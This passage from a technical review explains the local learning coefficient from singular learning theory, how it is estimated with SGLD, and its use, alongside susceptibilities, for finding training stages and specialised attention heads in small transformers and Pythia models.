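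The return seems to depend on the training method. It did not occur with plain stochastic gradient descent, and it disappeared when Sharon and Dar changed a setting in Adam to effectively switch off its rescaling. It also did not occur in vision transformers or in versions of ResNet-18 with about two-thirds of the usual width or less. These checks make it unlikely that the effect is an accident of one run, but they suggest that it may not apply to language models, most of which are transformers.

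Sharon and Dar divide training into three phases, in which the network learns general patterns, then memorises unusual or mislabelled images, and finally keeps changing after it fits everything. In the vision transformer, most layers' CKA maps had clear blocks that matched these phases, and the layers moved from one block to the next at about the same time. In ResNet-18, the blocks were fainter and only some layers' blocks lined up with the phases. Unlike CKA, the probes could also show that during the memorisation phase the decision regions of the transformer's deeper layers broke into more and smaller pieces, as one would expect if the network were making exceptions for individual images.

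The synchronised change across layers seems to conflict with the finding that lower layers settle before higher ones. Sharon and Dar attribute the synchrony to the transformer's skip connections. ResNet-18 also has skip connections, but its layers did not change together, so the connections can't be the whole explanation. Skip connections also make the result ambiguous, because a large change in one early block would appear at the same time in the CKA maps of all the blocks above it. Separately measuring what each block adds, as Diehl Martinez and colleagues did for Pythia, would show whether the blocks themselves change together.

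## What the local learning coefficient measures and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much the weights can vary before the loss rises, which probes, SVCCA and CKA do not measure. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models where many settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

### The volume of nearby weights with low loss

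Let w* be a local minimum of the loss L, averaged over all the data the network might meet. Pick a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of L(w*). A smaller tolerance leaves a smaller volume. Lau and colleagues define the LLC, λ, by how fast the volume shrinks as ε approaches 0:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, halving the tolerance adds λ bits to the information needed to specify weights that meet it. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty on a probe's weights.)

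Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The weights with loss at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is the length of that interval, 2√ε, and λ is the exponent of ε, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4.

| Loss | Volume at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Volume at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Shrinks by a factor of | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 | 1/2 | 1 |
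| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.22 | 0.0041 | 55 | 1/2 | 2 |

The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross whose arms narrow as ε falls. If both weights stay between −1 and 1, its area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε). The factor √ε gives the same λ as the loss w², while the logarithm slows the shrinking from 100-fold to 55-fold and makes m equal to 2.

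For a loss that is a product of even powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, λ is the smallest value of 1 divided by a weight's power (here 1/4), and m is the number of weights that tie for that value. Other losses need a change of variables first. Substituting w₂ = w₁v turns w₁² + w₂² into w₁²(1 + v²), but rescales areas by a factor of w₁, which raises the value for w₁ from 1/2 to 1. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a suitable change of variables exists for any analytic loss, meaning one that can be written as a power series around every point.

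### What curvature misses

Older measures of flatness rely on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. But losses with the same Hessian at a point can have different LLCs there. At w = 0, w⁴ and a constant loss both have a second derivative of 0, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 0. Similarly, the Hessians of w₁²w₂² and w₁⁴w₂⁴ are both zero at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. Conversely, 100w² is a hundred times as curved as w², but the volume of its low-loss region shrinks at the same rate, so its LLC is the same.

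Curvature also depends on how the network is parameterized. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes the Hessian but not the network's outputs. The LLC stays the same because this rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of variables, which can only stretch volumes by a limited factor and so doesn't affect the exponent.

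If the loss curves upwards in every direction, each of the d weights contributes 1/2 and the LLC is d/2. This is true of regular models, in which different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights has a first-order effect on the predictions. All minima of a regular model have the same LLC, so the LLC would be useless for tracking its training. Neural networks are not regular. For example, if a network outputs w₂w₁x and the right answer is always 0, its squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂², so its LLC is 1/2, while d/2 is 1.

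### Free energy and the reason to look for stages

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as examples arrive. The probability of a region of weights is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. After n examples, the free energy around a local minimum w* is approximately

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. The term nLₙ(w*) measures how badly the weights fit. The term λ log n arises because n examples can't reliably separate weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of such weights is roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n. A region with a worse fit can therefore be more probable if its LLC is low enough.

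Suppose the Lanyon model could settle in region A, without an induction circuit, or in region B, with one. B's loss is 0.01 lower, but its LLC is 20 higher. B has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 20 log n, which happens at about 20,000 examples. The switch is abrupt, with A about e⁴² times as probable as B at 15,000 examples and B about e⁴⁷ times as probable at 25,000.

A switch like this lowers the loss and raises the LLC. If gradient training behaved similarly, the LLC would stay level, rise, and level off again, which is why Hoogland and colleagues looked for developmental stages in the LLC curve.

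### How the estimator works

Measuring V(ε) directly is hopeless with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Imagine drawing weights with probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where β is a setting called the inverse temperature. If the volume follows ε^λ, a draw whose loss exceeds the minimum by ε has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε). The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers λ:

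λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ over the draws − Lₙ(w*))

For the loss w², the average excess is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, it is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4.

A large network has many minima, and unrestricted draws would spread across them. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, restricting the draws to one neighbourhood ties the theory to the network that training actually produced. Lau and colleagues do this with a penalty on distance, which makes the density proportional to

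exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where γ is the localisation strength. They draw from this "localised posterior" by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/2) × [nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance η

where η is the step size and ∇L_B is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch. Each step moves the weights downhill, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and shakes them. After enough steps, the loss stops rising and fluctuates around a steady level. The researcher discards the earlier part of the run, averages the batch losses from the rest, subtracts the checkpoint's own loss and multiplies by nβ. Repeating this with several independent runs, or chains, shows how much the estimate depends on the noise.

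### Choosing the settings

In theory, β should be 1/log n. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) could not get stable estimates for Pythia models with that value, so they used nβ = 30 and γ = 300.

These two settings determine which directions count. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the estimate for a purely quadratic loss. In the notation used here, it is

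λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

where μᵢ is the curvature along direction i. A direction adds nearly 1/2 if nβμᵢ is much larger than γ, and almost nothing if it is much smaller. With the Pythia settings, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute even half of its full amount.

Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't get far enough from the checkpoint and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. They recommend computing the acceptance probability from an older sampling method, which falls as these errors grow, and keeping it between 0.90 and 0.95. (Their instructions for correcting it seem to be reversed, since a value below this range calls for smaller steps.)

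They also recommend plotting the loss during sampling, because even a slow upward slope can mean the coefficient is seriously underestimated. A negative estimate usually means the sampler found lower loss than at the checkpoint. Raising γ can prevent this, but if γ is too large, the draws reflect the penalty more than the loss. To compare checkpoints, Lau and colleagues calibrate the settings once and then keep them fixed.

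### What an estimate costs

Each SGLD step needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three forward passes. For Pythia-6.9B, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 100 steps on batches of 32 texts, each 2,048 tokens long. That takes about as much computation as 1,200 forward passes on a batch, while CKA or a probe needs only one forward pass per text.

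One estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU, so a curve with 20 points would take about 70 GPU-hours, plus the runs needed to find good settings. This is still much less compute than training takes. The chains process about 26 million tokens, as many as 12 or 13 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps.

### Tests against known values

Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for very few networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that deriving one generally requires mathematics specific to the model, and gives upper bounds for some cases. The main exception is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices without nonlinearities. The earlier example w₂w₁x is the smallest. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficients of deep linear networks in 2024.

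Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. In some of them, they reduced the rank of the matrices to create more degeneracy. The estimates were close to the values from Aoyagi's formula across this range, both at the weights that generated the data and at minima found by gradient descent. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the sampler measures the LLC at one of them, so the two could differ slightly.

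*From Global to Local* (2025) used deep linear networks to benchmark samplers. The samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, gave the best estimates. Urdshals and colleagues used this kind of sampler for Pythia.

Success on deep linear networks is good evidence that the method works when the sampler runs for long enough. The evidence for language models is much weaker because their true learning coefficients are unknown and the sampling chains have been far shorter.

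| Network | Steps per chain | γ | True value known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 100 million weights | 50,000 | 1 | Yes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,500 to 3,000 | 1 | No |
| Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million weights | 200 | 100 | No |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100 | 300 | No |

Without a true value for comparison, researchers have to check whether the estimates are plausible. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Settings thought to favour simpler solutions produced lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

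Urdshals and colleagues compared the LLC with how far they could compress Pythia models. They rounded the weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, the size of this set rose linearly with the LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is weaker evidence of a link between the LLC and compressibility than the R² suggests, because both quantities rise during training and the fits left out the checkpoints that didn't follow a line.

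### The largest models with LLC curves

The largest model with a published LLC curve appears to be Pythia-6.9B. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, and left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable. The LLC rose smoothly in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Ji and colleagues mention that others have applied LLC-related methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but don't describe a curve across its training.

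Urdshals and colleagues' estimates for Pythia were in the hundreds, which they call unrealistic for networks with up to billions of weights. With nβ = 30, even an LLC of 100 means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 during sampling. A model that assigns equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8, so the sampler must have badly damaged the model's predictions. The estimates may still track something real about the loss landscape around the checkpoint, but they don't describe weights that work almost as well as the checkpoint.

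### How the estimate depends on scale

Ji and colleagues examined this problem at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, using a task that requires closing nested brackets. They treated each attention head and MLP as a separate component, 144 in total. Under standard settings, SGLD moved weights by several times their typical size. When a penalty was strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, the samples depended almost entirely on that penalty.

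They therefore restricted their measurements to a region in which the model's predictions barely changed. With disturbances of about 2.5% of a typical weight, curvature alone predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04%. At larger values of nβ/γ, corrections beyond curvature still typically made up only about 0.03% of the estimate. Close to these checkpoints, the LLC could therefore add almost nothing to the Hessian, although the theoretical case for the LLC is that it detects degeneracy that the Hessian misses.

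The estimate also kept growing with nβ, although in theory it should level off. In Pythia-1B, it roughly quadrupled each time nβ/γ rose tenfold, and grew even faster at the highest ratios, because there was no clear gap between steep and flat directions. A single LLC value for a language model therefore means little without the settings that produced it.

Urdshals and colleagues compare only estimates for the same model with the same settings, assuming that any distortion is similar throughout training. That assumption is reasonable for large changes in the estimate, but the mix of steep and flat directions can change during training, so fixed settings may distort early and late checkpoints differently. Recomputing the curve with several values of nβ and γ would show which turning points depend on the settings.

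### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature. The sampler slides downhill, and the usual estimate becomes

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖² / γ

With the Pythia settings and a gradient of length 1, the error is −3, which is small next to estimates in the hundreds. With a weaker penalty on distance, γ = 1, it would be −900 if the slope continued that far. A strong penalty therefore limits this error, but it also hides more of the flatter directions.

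In 2019 Toru Imai proposed an alternative estimate that doesn't subtract the checkpoint's loss. In the idealised distribution, the variance of the excess loss is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also gives λ. But on a plain slope, this estimate is wrong by the same amount as the one that subtracts the loss, but in the opposite direction. It also counts random variation between batches as variation between weights.

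Cai corrects for batch noise by measuring the loss several times at the same weights, on different batches, and subtracting the variance between measurements. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate at epoch 40. The uncorrected estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs, whereas the corrected estimate dipped in the middle of training and then rose. Batch noise can therefore change the shape of a curve as well as its height. The dip and rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of run and localisation strength, so they are unlikely to come from one setting.

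Ji and colleagues avoid the slope of the loss at the checkpoint by replacing the loss with the divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model. The checkpoint is then always an exact minimum, because its divergence from itself is zero. But the result measures how easily the predictions change rather than how easily the loss rises.

### Whether exact singularities matter in real networks

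The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory's predictions hold only with unrealistically large amounts of data. The number of examples needed could grow exponentially with the number of weights. The theory also assumes exact degeneracy, which the slightest imperfection can remove.

For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates when w is tiny. But at loss tolerances well above one millionth, the volume shrinks almost as it would for w⁴. The estimator with nβ = 10,000 gives about 0.27, which is wrong but arguably more informative than the true value about the loss landscape that a network encounters during training.

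The essay makes a similar point about the estimator in general, treating its result as a heat capacity, which in physics describes how average energy (here, the loss) responds to temperature. A heat capacity is meaningful whether or not the loss has an exact singularity. In one of the essay's counterexamples, singular learning theory poorly predicts the free energy of a two-layer linear network that learns a matrix whose singular values decline gradually, as they do in trained language models. This suggests that the successful tests on deep linear networks, where the degeneracy was exact, were unusually favourable, though it doesn't contradict them.

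### Simplicity, generalisation and gradient training

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on new data. Skalse describes a model with 15 parameters that can express polynomials up to the fourth degree. Its parameters are arranged so that a complicated polynomial has a lower learning coefficient than a simple one that fits the data equally well. A preference for low coefficients would make this model generalise worse. The theory describes the limit of infinite data, where Skalse says classical statistics already explains generalisation.

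Lau and colleagues accept the distinction and give their own example. A model with one parameter outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, the error grows as w¹⁶, so the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16, while f₁ has an LLC of 1/2. The LLC measures how precisely a particular model's weights have to be set, not how simple the resulting function is. Lau and colleagues suspect that the two are more closely related in neural networks, but this remains a conjecture.

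Daniel Murfet, a co-author of that paper, replied to Skalse in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with more parameters than examples can generalise, but agrees that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré adds that Skalse's preferred explanation also concerns singular models and could be studied alongside the learning coefficient. Murfet and Skalse agreed that the theory might help to explain abrupt changes during training, which is the most relevant point for tracking a network across checkpoints.

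That use has a different difficulty. The free energy formula describes Bayesian updating, but networks learn by gradient descent. Skalse doesn't regard this as a serious problem, because the two seem to favour similar solutions in experiments. Another commenter thinks the difference matters much more than people realise, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied a small network in 2023 and found that the loss fell as the LLC rose under both kinds of learning, but according to Urdshals and colleagues, only the Bayesian case has a mature theoretical explanation.

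Researchers can estimate the LLC without settling this question, because sampling around a checkpoint requires no assumption about how training reached it. The Bayesian theory matters when they interpret a rise in the estimate between two plateaus as a switch from a simpler solution to a more complex one.

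## Training stages found with the local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether plateaus in the LLC curve mark important changes in a network. They trained two small transformers, divided each run into stages at the plateaus, and looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

### How the boundaries are placed

The estimates are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve before calculating its slope. They measured the slope against the logarithm of the training step because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. A stage boundary is a checkpoint where this slope is zero. The boundary is easy to find when the LLC turns from rising to falling, because the slope has to pass through zero. If the LLC only slows before rising again, the slope may stay above zero, and the researcher must decide how small a slope counts as a plateau.

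With these settings fixed, a program can place the boundaries without further human judgement. But their positions depend on the settings, including the checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing.

### Five stages in a language model

The language model had about three million weights, in two layers of eight attention heads each, with no MLPs. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found induction circuits in similar models. They trained it for 50,000 steps on a public collection of text and identified five stages from the LLC curve.

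| Stage | Training steps | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned bigrams (which token tends to follow the current one) |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads developed, and the model made better use of earlier text |
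| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | None found |

During LM2, the model got better at completing words in real text that its tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "Linux". During LM3 and LM4, it got better at completing "Dursley" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, but only where the name had already appeared in the text.

The LLC curve provided only the dates in the table, and the last column came from separate measurements. For bigrams, the researchers compared the model's predictions with bigram frequencies in the training text and found the closest match around the end of LM1. For previous-token heads, they generated 10,000 random token sequences and measured how much attention each head paid to the preceding token. For induction heads, they put the same token in a random sequence twice and measured how strongly each head attended from the second occurrence to the first. Random sequences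 are useful here because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help the model. To measure how much the model used earlier text, they subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th.

The LLC curve would have shown someone unfamiliar with induction heads that something happened between steps 8,500 and 17,000, but given them little idea what to measure.

### Where the stages and the circuit do not line up

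The LLC fell during LM3, while the previous-token heads were forming. In the earlier free energy example, by contrast, a model that gains an induction circuit moves to a solution with a higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall is related to interactions between heads, and they note that a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but they have no full theory of these falls. The direction of the curve is a poor guide to whether a model is gaining or losing abilities.

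LM5 takes up about two-thirds of the run, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change to match it. When they repeated the experiment with five seeds, LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, but in three of the runs the procedure split LM5 further. The LLC estimates are noisiest late in training, so these extra boundaries may just reflect that noise. The model could also have been learning something that none of the measurements covered.

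The induction circuit began to form well before the stages that match it. Two heads "compose" when the later one reads from directions in activation space that the earlier one writes to. A score for this can be calculated from the weights alone:

‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

Here the matrix W determines what the earlier head writes, and the matrix M determines where the later head attends. The score is zero if nothing the earlier head writes affects the later head's attention. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would become previous-token and induction heads started to compose during LM2, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. They also saw some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token in LM2, so composition may have started only shortly before attention patterns changed. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) reported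 that the score started to rise around step 2,000 and rose faster from about step 8,500.

The LLC curve has no stage boundary near step 2,000. Researchers therefore found the earliest sign of the induction circuit with a measurement designed for attention heads, and they already knew which heads to look at.

There is separate evidence that the circuit itself causes the improvement in using earlier text. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues built each token's record of its predecessor into the attention computation. One-layer models then learned a way of using earlier text that they otherwise never learned, and deeper models learned it sooner. Hoogland and colleagues have no comparable experiment for the LLC, and leave to future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

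### The regression model and the Hessian

The second model was a transformer with about 50,000 weights. Each input was a list of examples (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. The weighting was different for every list, so the model had to infer it from the earlier examples to predict the next y.

| Stage | Training steps | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | The model learned to predict about zero, the best guess without using the examples |
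| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights near the output went to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | The same collapse continued and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | None found |

The LLC fell sharply during LR3 and LR4, this time plausibly because weights that feed into a normalisation weight of zero no longer affect the output and can vary freely. The model was becoming simpler as measured by the LLC, while also becoming less reliable on unusual inputs. All five seeds gave the same five stages, with very little variation.

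The first two boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC was most useful for the two later ones.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with two summaries of the Hessian: its trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions, and its largest eigenvalues, which give the curvature in the steepest directions. The Hessian summaries showed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, for example, curvature was falling while the LLC was still rising.

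This is good evidence against using those two summaries to find stages, but weaker evidence that curvature lacks the information needed to find them. A few steep directions dominate both summaries, whereas the LLC estimator gives every steep direction roughly equal weight. Near Pythia-1B's checkpoints, Ji and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the LLC estimate from curvature alone. The same might be true of the regression model. If so, the Hessian's full set of eigenvalues would show the stage boundaries that the trace missed.

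### A transformer that learns to sort

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied how a transformer with one layer and two attention heads learned to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The model was small enough to interpret from its weights, so they could calculate which numbers each head would copy into the output if it attended to them.

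During the first hundred steps or so, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both then levelled off while the two heads were copying overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers between them, and both the loss and the LLC fell. The heads also divided the numbers when Urdshals and Urdshals trained the model without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, so weight decay can't be the only reason the model became simpler.

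When the numbers in the training lists were closer together, the two heads didn't keep dividing the numbers between them. One head handled fewer and fewer numbers while the LLC kept falling. At the LLC's lowest point, that head switched to lowering the probability of the numbers that the other head was copying. The match between this turning point in the LLC and the change in how the model works is particularly clear because the change is visible in the weights.

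The other matches are less independent because Urdshals and Urdshals placed the boundaries partly by looking at the heads' weights. They say they would have missed the stage with overlapping heads if they had used only the minima and maxima of their measures. They also saw a slight fall in the LLC in a model with one head, which has no other head to share the numbers with, so some of the fall in the two-head model may have had another cause.

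A third setting is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that LLC curves track the onset of this improvement.

### Measuring one head or one kind of data

A single LLC for the whole network can't show which part of it changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC disturbs only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and freezes the rest. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different set of texts, such as code. Researchers can also combine the two.

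They applied both to the same three-million-weight language model. The heads' weight-refined curves were similar at first and then separated. A clustering program grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types the researchers had assigned by examining what each head did. Among the second-layer heads, those that followed a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower values than those that had memorised many common token combinations.

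The model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC at the end of training, but when the LLC was measured on code, one head had a clearly higher value. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues inferred that this head had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code, and tested this by switching off each head in turn. Without that head, the model did worst on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, as they had predicted. This is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because the LLC led to a specific prediction that a different method could have contradicted.

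The data-refined LLC may also help explain the fall during LM3. To test whether the heads were losing simpler patterns, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only such patterns, and used it to define the data. On this data, the LLC of several first-layer heads began to fall around LM3, while the LLC of second-layer heads rose. They interpret this as the two layers starting to jointly process more complicated token combinations. If so, part of the overall fall could come from first-layer heads losing what they had memorised, though that would still need a direct test.

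### Susceptibilities

Comparing a head's LLC on code and on ordinary text shows how it depends on a large change in the data, while a susceptibility measures the head's response to a very small change.

Suppose a researcher slightly increases the weight of one token y, in its context x, in the training data. The loss becomes L + h(ℓ − L), where ℓ is the loss on that token, L is the average loss and h is the extra weight. Let φ be the rise in the average loss when only head C's weights are disturbed. The sampler draws weights with probability proportional to e^(−nβ × loss), so differentiating the average of φ with respect to h gives −nβ times the covariance of φ and ℓ − L. Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

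χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

To estimate χ, the researcher disturbs the head many times and records both quantities. Suppose three disturbances of an induction head raise the Lanyon model's average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and its loss on the second "Lanyon" by 1, 2 and 3. The covariance is 0.06, so χ is −0.06. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because the disturbances that raise the average loss most also make this token less likely. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

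Wang, Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head in the three-million-weight model, giving each token a list of 16 numbers. They then plotted the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. Tokens lie close together on the plot if the heads respond to them similarly.

The researchers coloured the tokens by eight categories, such as word endings, numbers and repeated pairs. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the long, thin cloud of points thickened as the repeated pairs moved to one side. Measurements without UMAP support this. Susceptibilities for repeated pairs began to change slowly around step 2,000, then rapidly sometime before step 10,000. The slow start agrees with the composition scores and comes well before the LLC boundary at step 6,500.

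The plots also showed some of the spaces and line breaks unexpectedly splitting off from the main cloud and later forming a fin-shaped group. On average, tokens further out along the fin followed longer runs of spaces, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. Wang, Baker and colleagues don't know how it does this, and they warn that the fin may depend on their tokenizer, which produces many separate spaces. Three other seeds gave very similar plots.

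*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to Pythia-14M. It groups 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities and finds that the model responds distinctively to hundreds of patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that half of these token groups match features that a sparse autoencoder found in Pythia-70M.

### Changing the data to change the circuit

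*Patterning* turns the method around. If susceptibilities show how the data affect a structure inside a network, they should also show which data to change in order to strengthen or weaken that structure. With heads as the rows of a matrix χ and tokens as its columns, a small change dh in the tokens' weights changes the measurements of the heads by dμ = χ dh. The smallest change in the data that would produce a desired dμ is

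dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

For the induction circuit, this reduces to finding the tokens most strongly tied to it and changing their weight in the loss. Wang and Murfet retrained the language model with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and more strongly. Models with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head, and those with a weight of 4 often had three.

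This experiment shows that the chosen tokens matter for the circuit, which a correlation between curves could not show. But susceptibilities may not have been needed to choose them. Many of the tokens were second occurrences of rare terms, so a short program that marks repeated pairs might have picked a similar set. Retraining on the tokens that program marks would be a useful comparison.

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet tested a prediction about the LLC by training transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was properly nested. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only checking that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. Because both rules fit the data perfectly, the theory predicts that training will favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet then designed two new datasets, one to raise the LLC of each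 rule, and trained 100 models on each dataset. They tested the models on strings that had equal counts but weren't properly nested, where models that check nesting have accuracy near 1 and models that only count have accuracy near 0.

| Training data | Predicted effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Designed to penalise nesting | Higher LLC for nesting | As predicted | 0.004 |
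| Designed to penalise counting | Higher LLC for counting | Lower LLC for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

The first dataset worked as the theory predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The second also moved the models in the intended direction, but for a reason the researchers hadn't predicted. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on very small changes. The difference between the two LLCs still correctly predicted the outcome in both cases. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training tends to reach solutions with a lower LLC more strongly than it supports the method for controlling them.

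### How far a chosen dataset acts as a label

The refined versions of the LLC rely more on labels than the original does. To find that an induction head specializes in code, researchers first had to suspect that the difference between code and other text would matter, and separate the two. Giving a whole dataset one label takes far less work than labelling tokens, but it still limits what researchers can discover.

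The resemblance is closer in Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer to predict the movements of particles that collide in a box. For each arrangement x of the particles, they calculated the total force of all collisions, ψ(x), and measured how the model would respond if the data gave more weight to arrangements with a high ψ:

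χ = −Cov_w(φ(w), Cov_x(ψ(x), ℓ(x, w)))

The inner covariance, taken over the data, measures whether the model with weights w does worse when there are more collisions. The outer covariance, taken over perturbed weights, measures how this varies with φ, the loss of the perturbed model. Here ψ is a number attached to each example, like the labels used to train a ridge regression probe. If ψ were 1 for repeated names and 0 otherwise, it would contain the same information as the labels for a probe on the Lanyon model.

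A probe uses the labels to test whether collisions can be read from the activations, while the susceptibility uses them to test whether the weights are suited to predicting collisions. When Hitchcock and colleagues disturbed only the attention heads, the susceptibility changed from positive to negative just as the model's error on colliding particles was falling quickly. When they disturbed all the weights, the susceptibility stayed flat, so a researcher who chose the right property but disturbed the wrong part of the network would have missed the change.

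| Measurement | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|
| LLC of the whole network | Nothing beyond the training data and loss |
| LLC of one head | A choice of weights |
| LLC on code | A dataset of one kind |
| Susceptibility to collision force | A number for every example |
| Susceptibilities for individual tokens | Nothing at first, but categories help to interpret them |

The spacing fin is an intermediate case. The colours made it easy to notice because "spacing" was one of the eight categories, but no category covered the number of spaces before a token, which turned out to be the interesting part. Individual token susceptibilities therefore seem better suited to discovery than a property chosen in advance.

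As with probes, testing additional properties takes little computation. Hitchcock and colleagues note that most of the computation goes into sampling the weights, and the same samples work for many choices of ψ. Testing many properties also makes it more likely that one of them will change at an interesting time by chance.

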